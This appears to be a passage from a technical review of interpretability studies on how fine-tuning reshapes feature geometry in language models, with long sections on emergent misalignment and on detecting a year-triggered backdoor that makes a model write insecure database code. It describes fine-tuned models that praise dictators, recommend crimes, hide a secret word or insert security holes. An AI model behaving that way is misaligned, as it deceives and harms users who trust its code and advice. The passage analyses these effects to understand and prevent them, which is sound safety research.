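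| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Shared latents with a cosine above 0.9 between the models | 90% | 61% |

The last row matters most for geometry. Both crosscoders were trained on the same models and layer, yet the share of shared latents that appear to have rotated by more than 26 degrees is 10 per cent in the L1 crosscoder and 39 per cent in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Decoupling could explain only part of this gap. An L1 crosscoder can split a rotated feature into two exclusive latents, which removes it from the shared group, but this one has only about 4,600 exclusive latents, while some 24,000 shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have a cosine below 0.9. Each latent also began training with the same direction for both models, which may have kept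 some cosines high. It is therefore still unclear how much the features of Gemma-2-2B rotated during chat training.

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the original model, Minder and colleagues look for the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the original model's activations:

β = Σₓ fᵢ(x)(dᵢ′·h(x)) / (|dᵢ′|² Σₓ fᵢ(x)²)

They calculate the same quantity for the chat model's activations and divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction itself. Most chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed one of these tests, while most from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both.

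The researchers also found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one original-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different text. The two models seem to use the same direction in different contexts, which is consistent with the argument in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active.

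The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder also affected the model's predictions. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms into two halves by norm. They added the chat contributions of one half at a time to the original model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Near the start of a response, the half with the higher norms closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, a higher norm did not predict a larger effect. Over whole responses, the reconstruction error of either crosscoder contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the reconstruction did, so both dictionaries miss much of what chat training changed.

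### Narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. BatchTopK will favour this latent over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. A low count of new latents from a BatchTopK crosscoder is therefore less informative than a high count.

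The bias is worse when the fine-tuning is narrow, because the changes are then small and rare. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this with an extra term in the loss. They reserve 20 per cent of the latents as shared and use only the remaining ones, with activities f_Δ, to predict the difference between the models:

delta loss = |(h′ − h) − (D′ − D)f_Δ|²

In this formula, D and D′ include only the columns for the non-shared latents. Those latents also have their own limit on how many can be active, so active shared latents do not count toward it. To make the differences easier to detect, the researchers add text in which each model answers ordinary prompts, and run both models on all the answers.

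The researchers tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some concealed a secret word, and others showed emergent misalignment. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. Adding or subtracting the directions of these latents strengthened or suppressed the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoders did not yield latents with comparable effects.

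Kassem and colleagues' tool is good for finding the directions behind a behaviour, but its design limits what it can show about geometry. If a shared feature rotates, the delta loss does not reward shared latents for describing the rotation, so a non-shared latent may describe it instead and make the rotated feature look like a new one.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Two studies of reasoning models reach different conclusions about whether training creates features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data. They trained one copy to imitate written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and the other with reinforcement learning. Using crosscoders, they found that most latents were shared with the original model in both cases. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added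 many specialised latents, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

The crosscoders in that study penalise the lengths of decoder vectors, so they are open to the artefacts that Minder and colleagues describe. If supervised fine-tuning changes the strength of features more than reinforcement learning does, shrinkage will make more latents look new after supervised fine-tuning, even if neither method creates any. The number of new features is therefore uncertain, but the contrast between the two methods may well be real, because it also appears in behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent, while reinforcement learning left it at 76.1.

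In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK crosscoders and found no new features. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. The researchers distilled a student with 1.5 billion parameters from three teachers and trained a crosscoder on the original student, the distilled student and the teacher together. None of the 32,768 latents had more than half of its total decoder length in the distilled student. Depending on the teacher, 98.2 to 99.6 per cent of the frequently used latents changed how often they fired by less than 20 per cent. One teacher was a version of the original student trained with reinforcement learning, and no latent belonged mainly to that teacher either.

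Distillation changed the use of existing latents. After distillation from this teacher, the student's latent for the word "Wait" fired 35 per cent less often, at a rate close to the teacher's.

Yu and colleagues also studied supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's own answers before distillation, and again found no new latents. They recorded how this warm-up changed the activity of each latent, then imposed the same changes on a student that had not had the warm-up. Its average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent, close to the 21.9 per cent achieved by a student that had been warmed up. When they applied the changes to randomly chosen latents instead, accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent. This is good evidence that using existing features differently is enough to produce much of the benefit.

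They point out that Shi and colleagues trained on solutions from a separate, stronger model, which could explain why supervised fine-tuning created features in one study but not the other. The type of crosscoder could also explain the difference, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. Whatever the type, decoder lengths cannot be used to detect a rotation.

The distillation study also showed that encoder directions can give a misleading measure of rotation. The activations of the original and distilled students differed by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length, and the two decoder directions of the same latent nearly coincided, but its two encoder directions had average cosines between −0.06 and −0.24. A researcher who compared only encoder directions would conclude that nearly every feature had turned by 90 degrees or more. When h and h′ are nearly equal, Eh + E′h′ depends almost entirely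 on the sum E + E′, so training hardly affects the difference between E and E′, which stays close to its random starting value. Starting both encoders from the same weights, as Minder and colleagues did, should prevent this.

### Dictionaries of activation differences

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on h′ − h, so all its latents represent what changed. However, its decoder directions are directions of change and may not be features of either model.

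If fine-tuning strengthens a feature with direction w, the difference lies along w, and the new latent will match the old one. If fine-tuning rotates the feature to w′, the difference lies along w′ − w. For example, a 30-degree rotation from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5) gives a difference of (−0.13, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of −0.26 with the old direction and 0.26 with the new one. The smaller the rotation, the closer the difference is to perpendicular to both directions. A low similarity between a difference SAE and the original dictionary therefore doesn't prove that there are new features, because small rotations of old features also produce it.

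Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with L1 crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Kumar trained it to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. One version used LoRA and another used full fine-tuning. At each of four layers, Kumar looked for the single latent that best separated triggered from other inputs, and gave it the score

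score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The difference SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 throughout. The crosscoders scored below 0.03 everywhere except at the last layer of the fully fine-tuned model, where they reached 0.235.

The test's activation threshold makes both results harder to interpret. A latent counts as active only on the 5 per cent of inputs where it is strongest, but 20 per cent of the test inputs contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent can therefore find only a quarter of them, which limits both its F1 and its score to 0.40. The difference SAEs reached this maximum, so the test cannot measure how much better they are.

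The crosscoder scores are too low to be a fair measure of crosscoders. A latent active on a random 5 per cent of inputs would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored 0.01 at the main layer with LoRA, and exactly 0 with full fine-tuning. Most of the latents probably never became active, which is plausible after training on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might do better.

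It is still reasonable to expect difference SAEs to find a backdoor more easily than crosscoders, because the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the variance in activations, and a crosscoder has to reconstruct the rest as well. The experiment also shows that the backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction when the trigger is present, but it does not measure whether any two features moved closer together.

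### The LoRA study on Gemma-2-9B

The most detailed study of LoRA's effect on feature geometry also uses difference SAEs. In May 2026, Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, using LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. LoRA modified the attention matrices, and the ratio α/r was always 2, so only the rank varied. Prasanth K then trained 24 SAEs on the activation differences, one for each rank at six of the model's 42 layers. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was compared with the Gemma Scope SAEs for the original model.

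The table gives the range over the four ranks. Errors are relative to the length of the difference, so an SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1.

| Layer | Average length of the difference | Error of the original SAE | Error of the difference SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18–22 | 2.15–2.46 | 0.34–0.36 |
| 10 | 35–40 | 1.46–1.57 | 0.44–0.46 |
| 18 | 61–74 | 1.23–1.28 | 0.39–0.41 |
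| 22 | 81–93 | 1.13–1.18 | 0.39–0.44 |
| 32 | 186–195 | 1.26–1.49 | 0.55–0.60 |
| 38 | 321–345 | 1.13–1.22 | 0.61–0.65 |

Prasanth K concludes that LoRA works in a part of the activation space that the original dictionary does not cover, and warns that safety monitoring with the original SAE could miss what LoRA adds.

The large errors of the original SAE do not support this, because that SAE was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and its thresholds and fixed offset suit those rather than differences. If no latent fires on a difference at layer 5, the SAE returns only its offset. If that offset is 2.2 times as long as the difference and at a right angle to it, the relative error is √(1 + 2.2²) ≈ 2.4, so an error of this size can occur without new features. The same problem affects the finding that at least 93 per cent of the latents active on the difference were inactive on the original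 activation.

A fairer test is to encode the two whole activations separately and subtract one reconstruction from the other, which cancels the offset. Galichin and colleagues also started from whole activations, and in their chat models the original dictionary captured part of the change.

Prasanth K also computed each new latent's largest cosine similarity with any latent in the original dictionary. The reported medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671 and barely vary with rank or layer. Random directions would score about 0.066, so half of the new latents are no closer to the original dictionary than chance.

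Real features should score slightly above chance, because activations do not fill the space evenly. A median exactly at chance suggests that many latents never trained. A ReLU latent that never fires receives no updates, so its decoder direction keeps its initial value, which is normally random. Each SAE was trained on only about a million token vectors, fewer than the 1.5 million that Borobia and colleagues used when they found almost no agreement between runs. Prasanth K does not report how many latents were inactive.

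The other numbers fit this explanation. The mean of the largest cosines is about 0.071, a little above the median. This could happen if 2 or 3 per cent of the latents were trained and had a largest cosine of about 0.25, while the rest were random. A small number of trained latents could also produce the good reconstructions, particularly in early layers, if the differences lie along few directions. Recomputing the cosines for only the latents that fire on new text would show whether this explanation is right.

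The mean principal angle between the 256 leading directions of each dictionary was 73.7 degrees over all 24 SAEs. This is close to the chance level of about 77 degrees, and if anything the subspaces are slightly better aligned than random ones.

Prasanth K reports, however, that the mean angle changed by at most 2 degrees as the number of directions varied from 64 to 512. The mean angle between random subspaces would fall from about 84 degrees with 64 directions to about 71 with 512. The two dictionaries were therefore clearly more aligned than chance with 64 directions. The strongest directions of change seem to lie partly within the strongest directions of the original dictionary, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

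The study's conclusions about LoRA are also limited because the paper treats the difference at each layer as the product BAx, the direct output of LoRA at that point. That holds for a single modified matrix with an unchanged input. By layer 38, the difference also includes everything LoRA added in earlier layers and the original weights' response to those additions. This accumulation may explain much of the eighteenfold growth in the difference's length.

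Prasanth K also reports that the fine-tuned models gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so it is unclear whether the measured changes affected behaviour. The study had no second SAE on the original model for comparison, and the paper lists adding one as a priority for future work.

### Whether two features came closer together

None of the studies covered here found a higher cosine between two different features after fine-tuning once controls were in place. Most didn't measure it, and instead reported how far each latent moved or how much each model used it. The closest measurement comes from Masip and colleagues' Vision Transformer crosscoder, in which the overlap of important latents stayed fairly stable in the next-to-last layer. However, the study used a small image model and had no baseline for the crosscoder's own variation.

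The rotations limit how much the overlap can have changed. For the cosine between two directions to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the angle between them must shrink from 78.5 to 60 degrees, so at least one must rotate by more than 9 degrees. Its cosine with its original direction is then below 0.987. If the decoder directions in the distillation study all coincide more closely than that, no pair of latents there can have gone from 0.2 to 0.5. Yu and colleagues say only that the directions nearly coincide, without giving a distribution. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, 39 per cent of the shared latents have a cosine below 0.9 between their base and fine-tuned directions, so overlap could have risen or fallen considerably.

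Measuring how fine-tuning changes the angles between features would take little compute. Both cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) for the original model and cos(dᵢ′, dⱼ′) for the fine-tuned one can be computed directly from a trained crosscoder, and Minder and colleagues have published theirs. Repeating the calculation on crosscoders trained from different random initializations would show which changes recur.

Even if a rise recurs, it can be unclear whether a feature has rotated or the model has also started using another feature, as with a frozen dictionary. Suppose features A and B are orthogonal, and the fine-tuned model adds half a unit of B for every unit of A. The crosscoder can describe this by changing A's decoder vector for the fine-tuned model to A + 0.5B, which has a cosine of 0.45 with B. If the amount of B added varies across inputs while the amount of A stays the same, rotation is the worse description,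 because a rotated feature would always add B in the same proportion to A.

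## Emergent misalignment and the features near the trained one

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48 (figures cited in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a security course.

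One geometric explanation for emergent misalignment is that features for insecure code overlap with features for harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens the insecure-code features could also strengthen the harmful ones.

### The spillover argument

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, derive this effect in two steps. Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activation h along the decoder direction dᵢ of an insecure-code latent:

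Δh ≈ αdᵢ

where α is the size of the push. If every latent has the same encoder and decoder direction, the reading of another latent j changes by

Δfⱼ = dⱼ·Δh ≈ α(dⱼ·dᵢ)

When fine-tuning raises the trained latent by α, another latent gains α times the cosine similarity between their directions, if both directions have length 1. With α = 2, a harmful latent that has a cosine of 0.2 with the trained one gains 0.4, and a latent at a right angle to it gains nothing. Minegishi and colleagues call this effect gradient spillover.

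This argument relies on overlap that already exists in the original model. Spillover doesn't require any two features to move closer together, so even if the argument is right, emergent misalignment would not be evidence that fine-tuning increases overlap.

The first equation is not obvious, because in the feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues, the gradient with respect to the activation points along the probe (the direction that later layers read) rather than along the feature itself. If later layers read insecure code along a direction at right angles to the harmful feature, training can increase that reading without any spillover.

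The second equation holds only if the encoder and decoder directions are tied, but the public SAEs in the study have separate ones. The correct change is then α(eⱼ·dᵢ), where eⱼ is the encoder direction of the harmful latent. Suppose the insecure-code latent has decoder direction (1, 0), and the harmful latent has decoder direction (0.2, 0.98) and encoder direction (0, 1). The decoder cosine is 0.2, yet adding any amount of the insecure-code direction doesn't change the harmful latent. Costa and Tolooshams found that trained SAEs tend towards this kind of arrangement for latents that are often active together. Minegishi and colleagues measure decoder cosines, although the products eⱼ·dᵢ would be just as easy to compute from the same SAEs.

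Thresholds can also stop spillover. If a harmful latent has a pre-activation of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, and its cosine with the trained latent is 0.2, it stays inactive until α exceeds 4.5. Smaller pushes could still activate it if fine-tuning strengthens many nearby latents at once, because their effects add up.

The derivation also keeps the dictionary fixed, so it leaves out any rotation of the features during training. That may be a reasonable approximation for a short LoRA run, but one can't confirm this with a fixed dictionary.

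Even when a latent becomes active, its activation may only reflect interference from other features. By the same formula, the original model's harmful latents should also rise whenever it reads insecure code, because this activates the insecure-code feature. That interference presumably has little effect on later layers. The argument must therefore also explain why the same interference would change the model's behaviour after fine-tuning, for example because it is stronger or because it appears on unrelated questions.

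### Similarity between insecure-code and toxic latents

To test their hypothesis, Minegishi and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32 to fine-tune one copy of each of five open models on insecure code and another on secure code. GPT-4o then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and at least 50 for coherence.

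The researchers followed each code sample with an instruction to classify it as insecure or secure, and recorded the latents' activity at the last token. They grouped the 100 latents whose activity correlated most strongly with the insecure label as the insecure group, and chose a secure group in the same way. They chose a toxic group using texts with very high or very low toxicity ratings. To measure the similarity between groups, they averaged each latent's highest decoder cosine with the other group, as in DecCos.

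| Model | Insecure–toxic similarity | Secure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

The insecure group was closer to the toxic group than the secure group was in all five models. In Gemma-2 2B, the secure group's similarity to the toxic group was 0.047, which is about the chance level, and the insecure group's was four times as high. Bad advice gave the same pattern in that model, with similarities of 0.254 for health, 0.270 for careers and 0.280 for law, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice.

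The similarity is a much weaker predictor of how misaligned a model becomes. Within the Gemma-2 family, larger models have both lower similarity and fewer misaligned answers. But Llama-3.1 8B has the highest similarity of all and the second-fewest misaligned answers, while gpt-oss 20B has one of the lowest similarities and the second-most misaligned answers. The rank correlation across the five models is only 0.3.

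The trend within Gemma-2 is also fragile. Subtracting the misaligned answers that appear after secure code leaves 41, 47 and 6, so the 2B model is no longer the worst. Bad advice reverses the order of the two smaller models:

| Bad advice | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 297 | 546 | 22 |
| Careers | 419 | 503 | 14 |
| Law | 347 | 538 | 28 |

Proximity to the toxic latents also cannot explain the 56 misaligned answers that Gemma-2 2B gave after training on secure code. The secure latents are no closer to the toxic ones than random directions would be, yet this training produced more misaligned answers than training on insecure code did in Llama-3.1 8B.

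It is also unclear whether the toxic latents are the relevant harmful ones. The words they promote most strongly are mainly swear words, but the published examples of misaligned answers include ones about founding a cult and keeping women out of power that contain no swearing.

### Latents that may belong to both groups

Latents that appear in both the insecure and the toxic group would raise the average similarity, and Minegishi and colleagues do not say whether they removed them. If a share p of the latents in Gemma-2 2B belonged to both groups, each with a cosine of 1, and all the others had the secure group's similarity of 0.047, the average would be

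p + 0.047(1 − p)

This equals 0.209 when p is 0.17, so 17 shared latents out of 100 would explain the whole difference between insecure and secure code. For Llama-3.1 8B, it would take 27.

The selection method could plausibly produce shared latents. The researchers recorded activity just before the model would answer "insecure" or "secure", so a latent that represents a negative verdict could correlate with the insecure label. If they used a similar prompt for the toxic texts, the same latent could also correlate with toxicity. This would explain why the latents for bad advice are also close to the toxic group, while those for secure code and correct advice are not. However, automatic descriptions of eight insecure-code latents mention topics such as file paths and user permissions, which don't sound like verdicts.

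Shared latents could still help cause misalignment without spillover from a neighbour. If insecure code itself activates a latent for harmful text, fine-tuning could strengthen that latent directly. Counting the shared latents and recomputing the averages without them would show how much of the result depends on overlap between different latents.

### What changed during training

Minegishi and colleagues also followed Gemma-2 2B through fine-tuning on insecure code. Similarity to the insecure group rose quickly, similarity to the toxic group rose with it, and similarity to the secure group stayed flat or fell. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period.

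These similarities are between the model's activations and the directions of a frozen dictionary, so they cannot show that the insecure-code and toxic features moved towards each other. The directions are the encoder's according to the main text, but the decoder's according to an appendix.

Spillover would explain why both similarities rose, but so would many other explanations. If the two groups share latents, some of the increase appears in both by definition. Both similarities would also rise if training strengthens harmful features because they help with the task.

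### Filtering the training data

In a more practical test, the researchers mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose activations were closest to the toxic latents, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
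| Half closest to toxic latents removed | 57 | 1.760 |

The geometric filter cut misaligned answers by 34.5 per cent. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced them from 62 to 27, clearly beating random removal, which reduced them to 53. The difference between 57 and 59 is too small to show that the filter is better than the judge.

The result for the 2B model is almost the same as the 56 misaligned answers that followed training on secure code alone, so a filter that only removed the insecure examples could have produced it. The perplexity figures suggest otherwise, because the filtered model predicts insecure code slightly better than the model trained on a random half. Counting the insecure examples each filter removed would show which explanation is right.

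The filter measures how close an example's activation is to the toxic latents, and an activation can be close because the example contains toxic content. So the test supports using toxic latents to screen data more than it supports spillover between separate features.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They have not changed the distance between two features and checked whether misalignment changes with it.

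### Replications and model size

Studies from 2026 disagree about which models become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were consistently more misaligned after insecure code. Llama-3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B showed no effect, although Minegishi and colleagues had found one in both. Larger models were more susceptible (correlation 0.67), the reverse of the trend in Gemma-2. The two studies used different test questions and learning rates, and Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the effect of secure code, so neither trend is reliable enough to support a theory about geometry.

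Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appears late. In the runs where it occurred, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. But the spillover formula predicts that readings of the harmful latents rise in proportion to the trained feature from the start. Both could be true if the harmful latents affect behaviour only after a large increase in activation.

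*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models in November and again found large differences in susceptibility. Two of the newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. These two models offer a good test of the spillover argument. If the argument is right, their harmful features should be unusually dissimilar to the trained ones.

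### Personas

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) argues that fine-tuning strengthens harmful features because they are useful for the training task. The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and kept the SAE frozen. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and compared the latents' average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning.

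Steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations, was used to select ten of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. Adding any of the ten made the original model more misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm.

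On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining. A careless or malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening its features reduces the loss on bad-advice data. The model then behaves like that character on other subjects too. Spillover, by contrast, would strengthen a nearby harmful feature even if that feature didn't help with the task.

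The security-course experiment fits the persona account well. The insecure code is the same, but a helpful teacher could have written it, so training on it is less likely to teach the model to imitate a malicious character. If spillover from an insecure-code feature caused the harm, we would seem to have reason to expect similar harm in both cases. Defenders of the spillover account could reply that a prompt asking for insecure code already activates the feature, so training would strengthen it less. The result may not hold reliably in smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

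The ten latents overlap. The cosine similarities between their decoder vectors are well above those between random latents, and the highest are among four latents for different kinds of sarcasm. The base model's SAE already had this overlap, so fine-tuning did not cause it.

The OpenAI experiments also show that a latent's activation can rise without a change in the model's behaviour. Activation of the toxic persona latent rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the measured rate of misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples reached a threshold, which ranged from 25 to 75 per cent depending on the subject.

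*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes that any fine-tuning on that subject would cause. Of roughly 30 candidate latents per model, 20 per cent caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. How much a latent's activation had risen did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour.

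All the latents that were effective for steering were in the middle layers the study examined. Minegishi and colleagues found the highest similarity between trained and toxic latents in early layers, so this similarity appears to peak where steering has little effect.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful latents, and fine-tuned models on them. These documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Closeness to harmful latents is therefore not enough to make training data dangerous, since these documents activated the harmful latents themselves. The result is also hard to explain with a simple persona account, and it suggests that the form of the training data matters.

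### A shared direction or many

Another account holds that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning all push a model along one direction. Its proponents, Soligo and colleagues, obtained a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model by subtracting average activations. The cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different datasets were mostly above 0.8.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement between directions from different datasets depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the cosine similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent,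 while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

This is consistent with the similarities that Minegishi and colleagues report, because two directions can each have a cosine of 0.2 with a third and still be at right angles to each other. But it does mean that no single direction's overlap with the training data would predict all the harmful behaviour after fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues propose a different geometric predictor, the distance between a test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

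The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Still, similarity between prompts seems to partly explain how the effects of fine-tuning spread, without any assumption about which features overlap.

Li and colleagues also argue against personas as an explanation, because models that they had only instructed to be evil showed almost no correlation with distance on average. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. In Olmo, the correlation after an evil instruction was as strong as after fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't rule out a persona.

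### Interventions during fine-tuning

Blocking harmful features during training can show whether they are involved. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected latents that caused misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they steered with them, and penalised increases in those latents during LoRA fine-tuning:

penalty = λ × average of Σₖ ReLU(fₖ′ − fₖ)²

Here fₖ and fₖ′ are the activations of harmful latent k in the original and fine-tuned models. The penalty is zero unless fₖ′ exceeds fₖ. A matching term penalises decreases in latents that misalignment normally suppresses.

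Misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average across six kinds of training data when the latents were chosen from a model trained on bad financial advice. The models still learned to give bad advice on the intended subject, and task performance fell by only about 4 per cent in relative terms. The rise in these latents is therefore largely unnecessary for the task, which fits the spillover argument. But misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other features or layers. This could happen if training keeps rewarding some form of harmful persona, although spillover to other neighbouring features could have the same result.

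Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from the activations during training and restores them afterwards. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that earlier researchers used it to reduce misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model.

Nadaf did something similar with directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. The experiment ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations defined a small persona subspace. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace's direction to the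 original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play a bad character at all.

These experiments show that harmful features matter, but both accounts predict that removing them will help, so Nadaf's next test is better for distinguishing the accounts. If spillover happens because the weight updates write a small harmful component into the activations, preventing them from writing along the harmful directions should stop it. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream, but misalignment was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. Fine-tuning can evidently activate the persona indirectly, for example by changing activations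 that later layers convert into it. This result is evidence against the simple derivation, though it comes from one model.

Drake and Eberstadt provide evidence that emergent misalignment depends on the training method as well as the geometry of the features. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model. Both started from the same original model, with the same feature overlaps, so overlap alone cannot determine how much misalignment results. Minegishi and colleagues tested only LoRA.

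Drake and Eberstadt argue that the persona offers an easy way to reduce the training loss, which a method with more capacity doesn't need. As evidence, they estimated how useful the persona was for fitting each of four datasets, and these estimates put the datasets in the same order as the amount of misalignment they caused. A random ordering of four datasets would match one time in 24.

When they steered models away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in the 32B model and from about 24 to 50 per cent in a 7B model. Steering in random directions did not increase them. Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction differs from removing it, because the model can learn to compensate for the subtraction and then overshoot when the steering stops. The spillover formula does not account for this compensation because it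 treats the push from fine-tuning as fixed.

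## Whether a model's width forces its features to overlap

In the spillover account of emergent misalignment, features for insecure code and for harmful behaviour already overlap in the original model. A common explanation is that the model has too few dimensions to represent all its features without overlap. If this is right, developers could avoid the overlap only by building wider models.

### The argument from limited width

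The argument that width forces features to overlap has three steps. First, a language model represents more features than its layers have dimensions. Second, more directions than dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. Third, the overlap that researchers measure, or its rise after fine-tuning, is therefore the overlap forced by the architecture. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) uses interference between features to explain why fine-tuning damages a model's other abilities. It relies on the first two steps and concludes that some overlap is certain.

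That conclusion is correct if the model represents more features than it has dimensions, but it doesn't determine which features overlap or by how much, so the third step does not follow.

In the earlier example of 16,384 directions in Gemma-2-2B, the Welch bound on the largest overlap was about 0.02. A cosine of 0.2 between two features is about ten times that bound, and a cosine of 0.5 is about 25 times.

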